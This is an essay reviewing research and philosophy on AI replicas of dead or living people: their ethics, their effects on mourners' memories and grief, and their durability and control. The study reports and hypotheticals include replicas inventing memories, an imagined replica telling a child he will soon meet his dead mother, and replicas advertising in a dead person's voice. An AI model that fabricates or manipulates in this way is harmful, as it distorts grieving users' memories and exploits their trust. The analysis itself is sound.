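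John Danaher and Sven Nyholm would allow replicas under certain conditions. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) lists five of them. The person must consent to the replica and its continued use, it must do some good, others must know what they are dealing with, someone must take proper steps against harm, and the occasion must not call for the person's real presence. Irene's novel meets the first two, and it meets the third if her husband labels the ending. The last condition is harder to apply, because some readers will want a novel to come from the author herself. In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher writes that the risks are significant and hard to mitigate.

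### One replica or several

A replica can write Irene's last chapters without knowing what she called her husband in private. Iglesias and colleagues imagine a single sophisticated system that holds private messages but uses them only after checking that it is talking to the partner. In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski say they think this is a mistake. Someone could trick a replica that knows everything into revealing secrets, and might learn a good deal from what it refused to discuss. Users also want different things from a replica. A widow might want her husband's replica to change as she grows older, while a historian would want it to stay as he was.

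They expect four common types:

| Type | Purpose | What it needs most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family heirloom | Conversation with relatives | Personality and memories of family life | A single manner for every relative |
| Public legacy | Meeting the public, online or in a museum | Public manner and expert opinions | Private memories and secrets |
| Research archive | Answering historians' questions | First-hand knowledge of a time, job or community | Personal quirks |
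| Project surrogate | Continuing unfinished work | Relevant skills, knowledge and values | Intimate memories |

Despite its name, the research archive is a replica, so a historian would have to check its answers against the documents.

*Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for keeping a person's replicas separate. A model that merged all of a grandmother's relationships might speak to her grandchildren as she once spoke to her lovers. Robo-Dad's lewd joke was a mild example of the same problem.

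Narrow replicas are also easier to judge. Irene's editor can say whether a chapter reads like her work, but nobody could check a system meant to be Irene in every respect. But each narrow replica preserves less of her. D'Alessandro and colleagues ask which of these replicas would be "(most) us". If none of them continues the person, that question matters much less, and a family can choose whichever replica suits their purpose.

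### Can a relationship continue with a replica?

A new writer can take over a novel without making it a different novel, but it is less clear that a relationship such as a marriage can continue when one of the people in it is replaced. The company You, Only Virtual promises customers that "you never have to say goodbye". In *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025) ask whether this could be literally true, so that talking to the replica would be a later stage of the relationship with the person.

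They don't think the obvious objection, that chatting with software is nothing like living with someone, is enough to show that a relationship can't continue with a replica. They imagine Zelle and Yani, who meet at a party, become friends, fall in love, marry, divorce and end up despising each other. The two have had one relationship throughout, so a relationship can survive enormous change.

Campbell and colleagues argue that a relationship can't survive the replacement of one of the two people in it. In the film *Swan Song*, a dying man named Cameron secretly lets a near-perfect clone with all his memories take his place at home. His wife, Poppy, doesn't notice. The philosophers change the story so that doctors then cure Cameron and he lives on elsewhere, which makes it hard to deny that he and the clone are two men. In their view, Poppy parted from Cameron on the day of the swap and began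 a new relationship with someone she had never met.

They support this with the case of Tara, who has identical twins, Sia and Dia, but believes that Dia died at birth. She takes Sia home. A week later someone steals Sia and leaves Dia in her place. Tara thinks she is still getting to know Sia, but the baby in her arms is Dia.

The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A relationship with a replica continues a relationship with a dead person only if the replica and the dead person are the same individual.
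2. They are not the same individual.
3. Therefore, the relationship with the replica does not continue the relationship with the dead person.

Campbell and colleagues support the second premise partly by claiming that language models probably have no real beliefs or memories, because they produce text from statistical patterns. Many people would dispute that claim, but the premise doesn't depend on it, since even a replica with beliefs could have far too few of the original person's.

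The first premise rests mainly on the swaps. Unlike with a griefbot, the original in these cases is still alive and someone is being deceived. But removing these features doesn't seem to strengthen the case for the replica. If Cameron had died and Poppy had learned the truth, she would have good reason to grieve for him, however fond she had become of the clone. Some relationships do survive a change of members. A patient can stay with the same medical practice for forty years while the doctors come and go, because any competent doctor can fill the role, but few people think their mother could be replaced like this.

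Campbell and colleagues accept that people may still keep up a relationship with the dead by telling stories about them, visiting the grave or carrying on a shared hobby. Using a griefbot might be another way to do this. Alan's daughter would then have two relationships, one with her father and one with a program that reminds her of him.

### Could the new relationship be as good?

She might not mind that the second relationship was new if it gave her what the first one had. Campbell and colleagues argue that it can't match the first in intrinsic value, which is what a relationship is worth apart from its effects. In a good close relationship, both people understand, trust and care about each other, and both choose to stay. They also have separate lives to talk about. If the daughter asked a griefbot what it had done that afternoon, it might say it had been baking blueberry muffins, though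 it had done nothing. It can't leave, however badly she treats it, and she may be able to delete it whenever she likes.

They compare this to a friendship between a woman named May and a man named Jay. Jay has no experiences, like the "zombie" replica that Karpus and Strasser imagined. He laughs at May's jokes, invents stories about his day and is free whenever she wants company. May knows that he feels nothing for her. Most people would prefer a friend who liked them, even if Jay never let May down.

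That is a convincing reason not to replace a living friend with Jay, but a bereaved daughter doesn't face that choice. She can't have her father back, so her alternatives to the griefbot are silence or an evening with someone else. Campbell and colleagues allow that a griefbot might be better for someone than a bad human relationship. They also think its practical benefits and harms will vary too much from person to person for philosophers to predict.

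People's standards may also change. Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, point out that if most mourners used griefbots, they would understand their loss differently. They might then judge griefbots by standards we can't predict now. A generation that grew up with griefbots might not find Jay such a poor friend.

### Do copies make a person less valuable?

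In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, Danaher and Nyholm (2024) consider whether copying people might lower their value, if people are valuable partly because they are scarce. They distinguish two kinds of scarcity. *Instrumental scarcity* is a person's inability to work on many things at once or to work forever. A replica could reduce it, since ten copies of Irene's replica could draft ten novels at the same time. *Intrinsic scarcity* is the fact that there is only one of you. Even a conjoined twin who had seen nearly everything you had seen couldn't replace you if you died. Replicas don't change this, and having many of them might make time with the real person seem more precious.

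Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, replies that nothing in the argument supports the claim that copies make the original less valuable. Sweeney, in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, agrees that avatars can't change how scarce people are, but thinks that using them can still undermine the value of being unique. The two positions are compatible. Posters of a painting don't create a second original, but people who see them every day may stop visiting the museum.

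In their 2024 commentary, Voinea and colleagues add *relational scarcity*, which comes from limits on the number and depth of relationships a person can maintain. A replica of a popular singer could chat with a million fans, but they think it couldn't deepen any of those relationships, because a relationship has intrinsic value only if both sides experience it. The replica might still help indirectly by leaving the singer more time for her family.

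That indirect benefit disappears when Alan dies, because he no longer has time to save. His replica could still tell jokes as he did and go over old memories with several relatives at once. Voinea and colleagues think this may preserve some of the value the relationships had for the people still alive.

Too many copies may also make each one less valuable. Irene left five novels, most of a sixth, and a note about one ending, but she never mentioned a sequel. A publisher could use her replica to bring out another novel every spring, and new readers might have trouble finding the novels that show how she saw the world.

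## What does talking to a replica do to mourners' memories and grief?

Much of what Alan's daughter knows about him exists only in her memory. If she talks to his replica every evening, some of what she later remembers about him may have come from the replica. She has less to check those memories against than readers of a sequel to Irene's novels, who can go back to the books Irene wrote herself. Talking to the replica may also comfort her, or make it harder for her to accept his death.

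### What mourners tell a replica

For *Remember You* (2026), Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a replica of a dead person for at least a month. Half had lost a grandparent and seven a parent. The other six simulated a boyfriend, a brother, an uncle, a friend, a teacher and a celebrity. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so they had to describe the person to it themselves.

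One woman wrote out how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. A man supplied phrases his friend used to repeat. Others gave the replica a voice made from old recordings. A 29-year-old woman told the chatbot Doubao about her grandmother's warm memories, illnesses and some regrets from her youth. She left out anything the family was ashamed of to protect her grandmother's privacy.

Users kept shaping the replica as they talked to it. When one woman thought it didn't sound like her father, she told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." More often, people gently interrupted the conversation. One man excused the replica of his uncle when it forgot things, reasoning that his uncle was old and that "it was normal for him to forget things."

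Each correction brings the replica closer to what the user remembers, even when that memory is wrong. Letters can contradict a family's memories, for instance by showing that a grandfather remembered as gentle once refused to speak to his brother for ten years. A replica that has only its user's description to draw on can do this only by accident.

### From stronger memories to doubtful ones

Li and Lan found that users' memories of the dead tended to change in a particular order, with the conversations first strengthening them. The chatbot kept returning to whatever the user had told it, and a 19-year-old said that this had deepened her vague memories of her grandmother. The conversations would not have given her the same practice at recalling memories she hadn't typed in.

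Users also began to idealise the dead. The woman who had corrected her father's replica said she would "gradually forget" how stubborn and stern he had been, "because I don't want my father to become like that." People do this without AI too. Pillay, in *‘The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative’*, quotes someone whose grandfather yelled at his wife all the time but became "the most wonderful man in the world" after he died. Li and Lan didn't compare users with mourners who had no replica, so they couldn't tell how much the replicas added to the idealising.

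Later, users brought their current lives into the conversation. A 20-year-old man showed his grandfather's replica new photographs of his village and felt that the relationship was continuing. To respond to material like this, a chatbot has to say things that nobody has told it.

The 29-year-old who had left out the family's shame showed her grandmother's replica an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but she had "wrapped it all around my neck instead." The granddaughter didn't remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had invented it, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

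The story fits what she had given the chatbot. She had shared warm memories and held back the painful ones, and a model continuing that description is more likely to produce an affectionate scolding than a quarrel about money.

Her case is evidence of doubt, but not yet of a false memory, because she noticed that she couldn't remember the scarf. Li and Lan don't report whether she later came to remember it. They interviewed people who were already using replicas, so they had no earlier accounts of the same memories to compare. They also asked users whether the AI had "subtly influenced" their actual memories, which may have led some to look for signs that it had.

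### Mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, has a name for what might have happened next. In *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, a paper from November 2026, she describes a harm that SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out in detail. It has three parts:

1. A replica generates something that misrepresents the dead person.
2. The user absorbs it into their memory of that person.
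3. The user's idea of who the person was then comes partly from the replica.

Ward accepts that people reconstruct their memories even without replicas. A woman's memories of her father can change when she imagines how he would have reacted to something, or when she hears her brother's version of an event. Ward thinks replicas carry a distinctive risk because users don't write the new material themselves and can't easily check it. The woman didn't write her brother's version either, but he was at the event, she can question him, and she probably knows how he exaggerates.

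Ward calls the mechanism *boundary conflation*. Whether a replica quotes a letter or invents a cottage in Whitby, its reply appears on the same screen, in the same style and apparently from the same person. She compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Because much of the book agrees with what you already know, you believe the parts that are new to you, including any that were invented and not marked as such.

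She thinks three other things make this worse: people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, they treat a source that responds to them as more capable than one that doesn't, and grief can make it harder to think clearly.

Ward argues that a replica gives users new information even when they say they want only a feeling of closeness. A son who asks his father's replica about today's news, for example, comes away with a belief about what his father would have thought, which an ordinary photograph wouldn't give him.

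Even if most of the replica's replies are harmless, their quantity could also crowd out the few things Alan's daughter remembers her father actually saying. If she reads 20 replies of 30 words every evening, after eleven days she will have read more of the replica's words than the average participant spoke in the two-hour interviews by Park and colleagues. After a year, she will have read about 34 times as many.

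According to SmarterArticles, Ward regards this risk as "contingent on design", since it arises when a system makes new claims and presents them in the same way as accurate ones. A builder can change either feature. Fredbot made no new claims because it answered only with sentences Fred Kurzweil had written, yet his son Ray said that using it felt "like talking to him", as Aeon's *Are chatbots of the dead a brilliant idea or a terrible one?* recounts. It could still mislead by answering a question about one subject with a sentence about another. If Ray asked whether his father had been happy in New York, the program might reply with a cheerful line Fred had written about a concert, which would not be Fred's answer to the question.

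A builder could also let the replica invent details and label them as invented. Some users replied to "Grandpa" even in Manning and colleagues' third-person version, which gives some reason to doubt that labels would be enough. Those users may have known what they were talking to, and the experiment didn't test which facts they later believed. But Alan's daughter might eventually forget that the cottage was labeled as invented and still remember the cottage.

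### How far the experiments on false memory apply

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot's misleading questions can give people false memories. According to its abstract, quoted in Doug Belshaw's *So far, so dystopian*, 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. People questioned by a chatbot running on a language model formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who filled in a survey.

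The chatbot produced at least 3 times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey, so the survey must have produced at least about 1.8 times as many as the control. Misleading questions therefore caused much of the effect even without a chatbot, and the chatbot made them more effective. It misled people in 36.4 percent of their responses. A week later, the chatbot users had as many of these false memories as before and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

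A newer experiment found a similar effect without any misleading questions. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes how Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno asked two commercial AI systems for neutral summaries of two short animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. When people who had seen a clip read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory of the clip shifted towards the summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found that chatbots can increase false memories by slipping small falsehoods into a conversation.

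Li and Lan cite a 2025 experiment by Pataranutaporn and others in which AI-edited pictures and videos also implanted false memories. Some mourners already make such videos. Pillay reports that Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, used an AI tool to animate a photograph of himself as a child in his late mother's arms. The photograph recorded a single instant, so the tool had to make up the movement.

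The laboratory differs from a mourner's evenings with a griefbot in several ways:

| | Chan and colleagues' experiment | A griefbot |
|---|---|---|
| What people remember | A video they have just watched | Years spent with someone |
| Source of the errors | Five questions written to mislead | Guesses where the records have gaps |
| Exposure | One session | Perhaps every day for months |
| Apparent speaker | An interviewer | A parent, partner or friend |
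| Way to check | Watch the video again | Often none |

Repetition, a trusted voice and the lack of any way to check could all make a griefbot more misleading than the chatbot in the experiment. But mourners know the dead far better than the participants knew the people in the video, and will probably reject a false claim that clashes with what they know. A false claim that fits the person and fills a gap in the mourner's memory is harder to reject. The woman with the scarf had no competing memory of that afternoon, just as some students in the stop-sign experiment may never have noticed the sign. A griefbot may therefore add false memories more often than it replaces true ones.

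Researchers could test this with replicas of living people. Adult children could spend a few weeks talking to a replica of their mother about their childhood, then describe the events it had mentioned. Their mother could say which ones she remembered. Her memory would be fallible too, but she could at least identify some invented events, such as the family considering a cottage in Whitby.

### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

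In their 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that people commonly keep up some relationship with a dead person and that this can be a normal part of grieving. A widow may ask herself what her husband would have said about a new job, or a father may bake a cake each year on his dead daughter's birthday. The book challenged the view, held by many Western therapists for much of the twentieth century, that mourners recovered by detaching themselves from the dead.

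The most respectable defence of griefbots is that they help mourners keep up a bond with the dead. Li and Lan suggest that talking to a replica can be a legitimate way of doing this, within reasonable limits, and Campbell and colleagues accept much the same. But a widow who talks to her dead husband normally has to draw on her own knowledge of him to supply his answers, whereas a griefbot supplies them for her.

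Critics think this difference could interfere with mourning. SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?* describes grief as a gradual change from an external relationship to an internal one, in which mourners carry part of the person within them. In theory, a griefbot could ease that change in the early months. Charley Burlock objected in *The Atlantic* in February 2026 that griefbots instead offer the fantasy of keeping the external relationship. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, told her that "in holding on, we can't make them part of ourselves."

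For some people, intense grief doesn't ease. The American Psychiatric Association's manual calls this prolonged grief disorder and allows a diagnosis in adults only if at least a year has passed since the death, whereas the World Health Organization's classification requires six months. Under the American criteria, the mourner must yearn for the dead person or be preoccupied with thoughts of them nearly every day, and have at least three of eight other symptoms, such as disbelief about the death, avoiding reminders that the person is dead, and intense loneliness. The grief must also cause serious distress or difficulty in daily life, and go beyond what the mourner's culture or religion would expect.

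A continuing bond and prolonged grief can look alike from the outside. A woman who talks to her dead mother every evening may be keeping up a comforting habit, or she may be unable to accept that her mother has died. If she uses a griefbot, it is also unclear whether the griefbot prolongs her grief or her grief led her to use it. People who yearn most for the dead may be the most likely to seek out a replica, so a survey could find more prolonged grief among users even if the replicas did them no harm.

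An overly flattering picture of the dead is similarly ambiguous. PsyPost's *Scientist explains psychological function eulogizing deceased* describes experiments on why people praise the dead. The researcher acknowledges, however, that such a picture can sometimes be a sign of complicated grief, an older term for much the same condition. The woman who wanted to forget that her father was stern may have been making peace with him or avoiding something painful.

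Companies can also treat ordinary sadness as a fault for their product to fix. *Never say goodbye* (2026) argues that AI grief technologies turn grief into a technical problem and rely on older psychological ideas of "normal" grief. Someone who still cries after eight months may come to think they are grieving badly and need software to speed it up.

### Why a replica can feel right

Participants in Manning and colleagues' experiment had only one session with their griefbots, but it affected some of them strongly. One woman said she felt she was "getting the closure I needed so bad." Another participant, whose grandmother had promised to visit her after dying, thanked the first-person version of the griefbot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again.

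Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man's griefbot described his stepfather's background accurately but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have. "It was like, okay, that's not him anymore," he said. The woman whose grandmother had promised to visit was bothered by some Spanish phrases. Her grandmother would have called her *mija* ("my daughter", a common endearment) but wouldn't have used the others. She took them "with a grain of salt" and carried on.

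According to the headline of Hulick (2026), AI "ghosts" can comfort mourners even when they get the facts wrong. That is a fair account of what participants said about comfort, but it doesn't show that the griefbots captured something deeper about the dead than facts. The researchers built them only from the participants' own short descriptions. A griefbot could therefore seem familiar even though everything in it came from the participant or the AI, just as a police sketch can seem familiar to the witness who described the face.

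A griefbot can resemble someone in ways that don't come from information about them. One griefbot asked a participant, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" The participant found this moving and wondered where it had come from. It probably came from the base model, and it would suit almost any kind relative talking to almost any caregiver. Another participant thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother than the first-person one, because her grandmother had tended to talk at people instead of with them. She hadn't told the researchers this. The third-person format produced long descriptions, which happened to resemble her grandmother's monologues.

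A fairer test would give each mourner two griefbots, one based on their own description and one based on a stranger's description of a relative of about the same age and background, with the names changed. If mourners found both equally convincing, the effect would come mostly from the base model and from what the mourners brought to the conversation. If they preferred their own, that would show only that the description mattered. To test whether a griefbot had kept anything of the dead person beyond the mourner's memories, researchers would have to build it from the person's own records and have someone else who knew the person judge it.

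A replica can give a mourner real comfort without preserving the person who died, just as a song can help someone grieve even though the singer never met that person. The comfort is evidence about the mourner, so a company can't use it to show that its product has preserved anyone.

### The case for using a griefbot

Many of Li and Lan's participants said their replica gave them relief they couldn't easily get elsewhere. One told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied, "What's done is done, you have to move forward." Psychologists call grief that other people don't recognise or make room for *disenfranchised grief*. Users could talk to a chatbot at three in the morning without worrying about wearing out a friend. The woman with the scarf compared hers to a crutch that could support her for a moment.

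Li and Lan say that earlier research on users found much the same attractions, including an unconditional presence, a private place to talk and the expectation of an answer. That research includes a 2023 study in which Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed people who had used chatbots while grieving.

Conversation may be especially useful to people who have left something unsaid. A 24-year-old in Li and Lan's study felt guilty because, while her grandmother was suffering, she had thought it might be better if her grandmother died. When she later called the replica, "it felt like she was forgiving me," she said, though she knew it wasn't real. Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn* describes a woman called Roro who made an AI version of her mother, put into words feelings she had never expressed and found a sense of closure.

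Therapists used imagined conversations with the dead before griefbots existed. In the psychiatrist Katherine Shear's treatment for prolonged grief, the patient speaks both parts of the conversation. She does this with a therapist, for a limited time, as one part of a longer treatment. If she asks her grandmother for forgiveness, she has to decide for herself how her grandmother would have answered. A griefbot generates the answer for her, and it would probably give almost any user a forgiving one, because its makers have trained the base model to be kind.

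That may not matter to someone who only needs to say the words aloud. It matters more if she comes to believe she now knows what her grandmother thought. The woman in Li and Lan's study seems not to have believed this, and she still felt better.

### Dependence and distress

Other people have had bad experiences. Lottie Hayton, a journalist in London, lost both parents suddenly in 2022 and recreated them with AI. She found the clumsy imitations uncanny and distressing, according to Live Science. Newer software might imitate her parents better, but participants in Manning and colleagues' study also worried about good imitations. One preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real".

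Their main fear was that they, or someone more vulnerable, would be unable to stop using a griefbot. The man whose griefbot had misjudged his stepfather's greeting imagined using one for months and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become." A woman who had lost her grandmother within the past year found the conversation meaningful but feared for her brother, who still asked how their grandmother could have done this to him. She thought he might become addicted to looking for an explanation, and that "no answer would ever be enough."

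These are predictions, since the participants had used each griefbot for only about 20 minutes. Only two of the 16 had lost the person less than a year earlier, and three had lost someone about 20 or more years earlier. The participants worried more about other people than about themselves, perhaps because they saw a real danger for the recently bereaved, or because they shared a general unease about AI.

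Li and Lan's participants had used replicas for much longer, typically for about six months and in two cases for two years. Many were wary of becoming too attached. A 20-year-old man was afraid that he would treat the replica as his friend and get hurt again when reminded that it was an AI. Some felt uncomfortable when they noticed that the replica was beginning to take the place of living people.

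A replica's mistakes sometimes helped mourners keep their distance. When a replica gave an illogical answer or contradicted a memory, it reminded the user that they were talking to software. As models improve, users will get fewer of these reminders. Even obvious mistakes don't always have this effect, as with the man who blamed his uncle's age for the replica's lapses.

A company's pricing can also affect attachment. In the article by Sisto, the philosopher Regina Fabry points out that with a subscription, what mourners can pay determines how often they can talk to a griefbot and how good its answers are. To find out whether daily use is harmful, a researcher would therefore have to separate the effect of grief from that of a price plan that limits or encourages use.

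Mourners can also find it painful to stop using a replica. The University of Cambridge describes an imaginary service, MaNana, that an adult uses to create a replica of their grandmother without her consent. The grandchild is comforted at first, but later feels that they have disrespected her memory and wants a meaningful way to turn the replica off. The company has no procedure for this, and deleting an account in a settings menu could feel like losing her a second time, or like an insult to her.

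Li and Lan conclude that replicas are neither helpful nor harmful in themselves. They think use is most compatible with healthy grieving when people remain aware of what the replica is, keep some emotional distance and have other sources of support. They are more concerned about users who can't disengage, persistently avoid the reality of the death or depend on the system emotionally. This advice is sensible, but it describes healthy and unhealthy use without showing that griefbots affect how well people grieve, since people who are already grieving well may also use a griefbot in healthier ways.

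Li and Lan's recruitment method probably made their findings more favourable. They recruited on social media, among people who discuss digital mourning, and required at least a month of use, which excluded anyone who found a replica horrible and quickly deleted it. In *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026) interviewed only potential users. They relied on journalists' reports for the experiences of actual users, and journalists tend to choose striking cases.

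None of these studies randomly assigned mourners to use a griefbot or go without, and none measured the same people's grief before they started and again a year later. Li and Lan call the long-term clinical effects unclear, and Manning and colleagues say that repeated use could have very different consequences from a single session. The interviews show that some people feel better after talking to a replica, but not whether they will feel better in a year than they would have without it.

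A useful trial would need more than one comparison. Some participants could talk to a griefbot, some to an ordinary supportive chatbot that imitates nobody, and others could read the dead person's own letters and messages. If the first two groups did equally well, imitating the dead person would have added no benefit beyond that of having something to talk to. To apply the American criteria for prolonged grief, researchers would have to follow everyone until at least a year after the death. They would also need to check participants' memories against the family's records, as well as ask how they felt. An ethics committee might well exclude people in severe distress, such as the brother who keeps asking how his grandmother could have done this to him. The trial would then leave out the people Manning's participants worried about most.

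## How long does a replica last, and who controls it?

A replica usually needs a company to run it and a base model to write its replies, and the model often comes from a second company. If either the service or the model becomes unavailable, the replica can stop working or change, even if every letter and recording used to build it survives. Several well-known services have closed, changed hands or moved into another business. Researchers who wanted to follow griefbot users for a year or more would need a service that stayed open and didn't change its software during the study.

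### When the company closes or changes its business

StoryFile went into bankruptcy in New York in 2024. It owed about $4.5 million and was planning a "fail-safe" to give families access to their material if it closed, according to Fortune (2024). That September, the US Trustee's Office, which oversees bankruptcies, asked the judge to reject the bidding rules for a sale, as Law360's *StoryFile, Inc* records. Key 7 Investment Company bought the assets, and StoryFile (2025) announced that new products and an updated brand would follow. The service survived, but families who had recorded a relative before the sale now depended on an owner the relative had not chosen.

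HereAfter is closing about five years after James Vlahos launched it, and customers now depend on its promise to let all of them download their recordings if it shut down. Previously, it offered MP3 copies only to customers on its unlimited plan, who had to ask by email. An audio file will play on almost any phone, but it doesn't include the program that matched a grandchild's question to the right story. HereAfter also sold a single-payment plan, which in practice lasted only as long as the company.

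Remento, a similar recording service, lets customers download everything at any time. This is safer than a promise to hand over files when the service shuts down, because a company that has run out of money may have no staff left to do it.

Eternos still operates, now as Uare.ai. Its first client, Michael Bommer, spent 25 hours talking to the company about his life and views. But most people who showed interest weren't preparing for death, and The American Bazaar reports that this persuaded the founder, Robert LoCascio, to change direction. In November 2025 the company announced $10.3 million of funding for digital versions of people's expertise and voice, according to *Uare.ai Raises $10.3M to Build the Future of Individual Artificial Intelligence*. The change doesn't require the company to switch off the replicas it made for dying customers, but its investors are now funding a different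 product.

A replica can also stop overnight. The company Forever Companion sold conversations with CarynAI, modelled on the influencer Caryn Marjorie. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* reports that the service went down shortly after police arrested the company's founder over a fire in his own apartment. The replica depended on one man's company, even though Marjorie was alive and fans were paying to use it.

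Archives have the same weakness if only one company's program can open them. Meta bought Limitless, whose Rewind app kept a searchable record of what its users did on their computers. Pscheid, who was promoting a rival product, writes in *Meta Acquires Limitless AI* that the app was due to shut down on 19 December 2025 and that users in the European Union and Britain lost the service immediately.

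### When the model changes or the supplier objects

Eternos built its replicas partly on models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, so a decision by any of those companies could affect the replicas. Suppliers often retire models. In 2023 OpenAI gave developers three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a model for writing computer code. Willison called this a "major strategic misstep".

People who talk to a chatbot for company notice when its model changes, even though they have no test like the ones programmers can run to check whether a new model does the old one's job. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that a companion they had known for months had turned cold. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Those companions weren't griefbots, and nobody seems to have published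 a before-and-after comparison of a griefbot whose base model changed.

The likely effect of a new model depends on how the builder made the replica. If it uses a prompt or retrieval, the builder can attach the same archive to the new model. Answers that quote or paraphrase the records should stay much the same, but extrapolated or invented answers may change. If Alan's replica has been telling his daughter about a cottage in Whitby that isn't in the archive, the new version may not recognise it, or may describe a caravan in Wales instead.

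Fine-tuning is harder to transfer. Methods such as LoRA add a small correction to a model's weights, and that correction works only with the weights it was trained on. To move the replica to a different model, the builder has to train a new correction from the original messages, which is impossible if the company deleted them after the first training.

Project December lost access to GPT-3 because Jason Rohrer refused OpenAI's conditions, which included monitoring of the conversations. "If you think about it, it's the most private conversation you can have," he said, as quoted by Futurism. On 1 September 2021 he posted the email that ended his access, calling it a "death sentence" for Samantha, one of the site's chatbots, according to NDTV. The decision covered the whole site, so customers who returned later with the same description of a dead relative got replies from a different model.

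Rohrer dismissed OpenAI's worry that a chatbot might encourage someone to kill themselves. The worry is reasonable for a service used by bereaved people, and Chinese law now requires companies to watch for that danger.

### How plain files compare

Text files, MP3s and ordinary image files don't depend on a particular company, but they can still be lost, as files on old floppy disks have been. New Design Congress recalls the old promise that data would last for ever on any medium, "a floppy disk, a tape, a USB key".

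Some invented figures show what makes the difference. Suppose a griefbot company has a 10 percent chance of closing in any year, and a copy of an archive has a 5 percent chance of being lost. After *n* years, the chance that at least one of *k* separate copies survives is:

1 − (1 − 0.95ⁿ)ᵏ

If someone checks the copies every year and replaces any that are missing, the archive is lost only if all the copies fail in the same year. If each of k copies has an independent 5% chance of failing each year, the archive's chance of surviving n years is (1 − 0.05ᵏ)ⁿ.

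| What the family relies on | Chance that it lasts 20 years |
|---|---|
| The company | 12% |
| One copy of the files | 36% |
| Three copies that nobody checks | 74% |
| Three copies, checked every year | 99.8% |

Real losses are less independent than assumed here, because one forgotten password can lock several copies and whoever clears the house may throw them all away. With these figures, a yearly check cuts the chance of losing all three copies from about one in four to one in 400. Paper needs less upkeep. Fredric Kurzweil's letters lasted half a century in a storage unit, and anyone who could open the unit could read them without software.

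A family with some technical skill can make a replica more durable by using a model whose weights anyone may download, and saving those weights with the archive. No supplier can then withdraw or update the model, though somebody still has to keep a computer that can run it. If the replica breaks, the family can build another from the archive, but they couldn't use the replica to recover a lost archive, because its answers wouldn't show which sentences Alan wrote.

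### Who can create, change or end a replica

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska describe three imaginary services in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), and each puts a different person in control.

With MaNana, the grandchild controls the replica, and the grandmother never consented to it. The company also has some control. Once the free premium trial ends, the replica starts recommending a food-delivery service in the grandmother's voice.

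With Paren't, a dying mother makes a replica of herself for her eight-year-old son. She has consented to it, but she can't supervise it after she dies. As it adapts to the boy, it begins to suggest that they will soon meet in person.

An elderly parent secretly pays for a twenty-year Stay subscription to comfort their adult children. After the funeral, one child ignores the replica and gets a barrage of emails from it. Another talks to it, finds it exhausting and wants it to stop, but the contract is between the dead parent and the company. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska conclude that services need consent from both the person they imitate and the people who will talk to the replica, and a dignified way to retire it.

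These cases show that control can be split among relatives and the company that runs a replica. Alan's widow, daughter and brother each have messages from him, so any of them could start a replica without asking the others. His widow could delete hers, but his brother's would remain. If one of them uses a commercial service, the company can change the instructions, raise the price, sell the business or close it, within whatever limits the contract and the law set.

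Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, thinks the risk of misuse should make people think twice about having a replica at all. Whoever hosts the replica could use it to advertise to the family, or reprogram it to support a cause the person hated. Advertisers have already used dead celebrities. A commercial made long after Fred Astaire's death showed him dancing with a Dirt Devil vacuum cleaner. Zohny adds that encryption and ownership records can't fully prevent misuse, because someone could interview the replica at length, record its answers and train a new model on them.

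Zohny directs this argument against a thought experiment by Iglesias and colleagues. A nuclear missile is about to hit, and a "Duplicator" can make a replica of you that may not be conscious but could look after your relationships and projects. Iglesias and colleagues suggest that leaving a replica might be better than leaving nothing. Zohny replies that making one also exposes you to misuse with no end date, which might be worse than leaving a project unfinished.

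Few replicas so far have had the chance to run for even ten years, which makes centuries of misuse look less likely. But a company that closes can still sell its files, and a buyer might want them for another purpose. A bigger problem for Zohny is that refusing to make a replica offers limited protection, since anyone with enough of Alan's messages could make one after his death. Recording himself would make a better imitation possible, but it would also give him the chance to say what he did and didn't want.

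Some companies already hold the records a replica would draw on. In December 2025 Meta received a patent, filed in 2023, on a language model that would keep a user's account active while the user took a break or after they died. The model would use the person's comments, likes and posts to respond to other users, and the patent also refers to simulated audio and video calls. In *Want to live forever?*, Munis (2026) quotes the patent's reasoning that the effect of an account falling silent is "much more severe and permanent" when its owner has died. Elaine Kasket, a psychologist who has studied digital remains for two decades, told her this made death sound "like an engagement problem".

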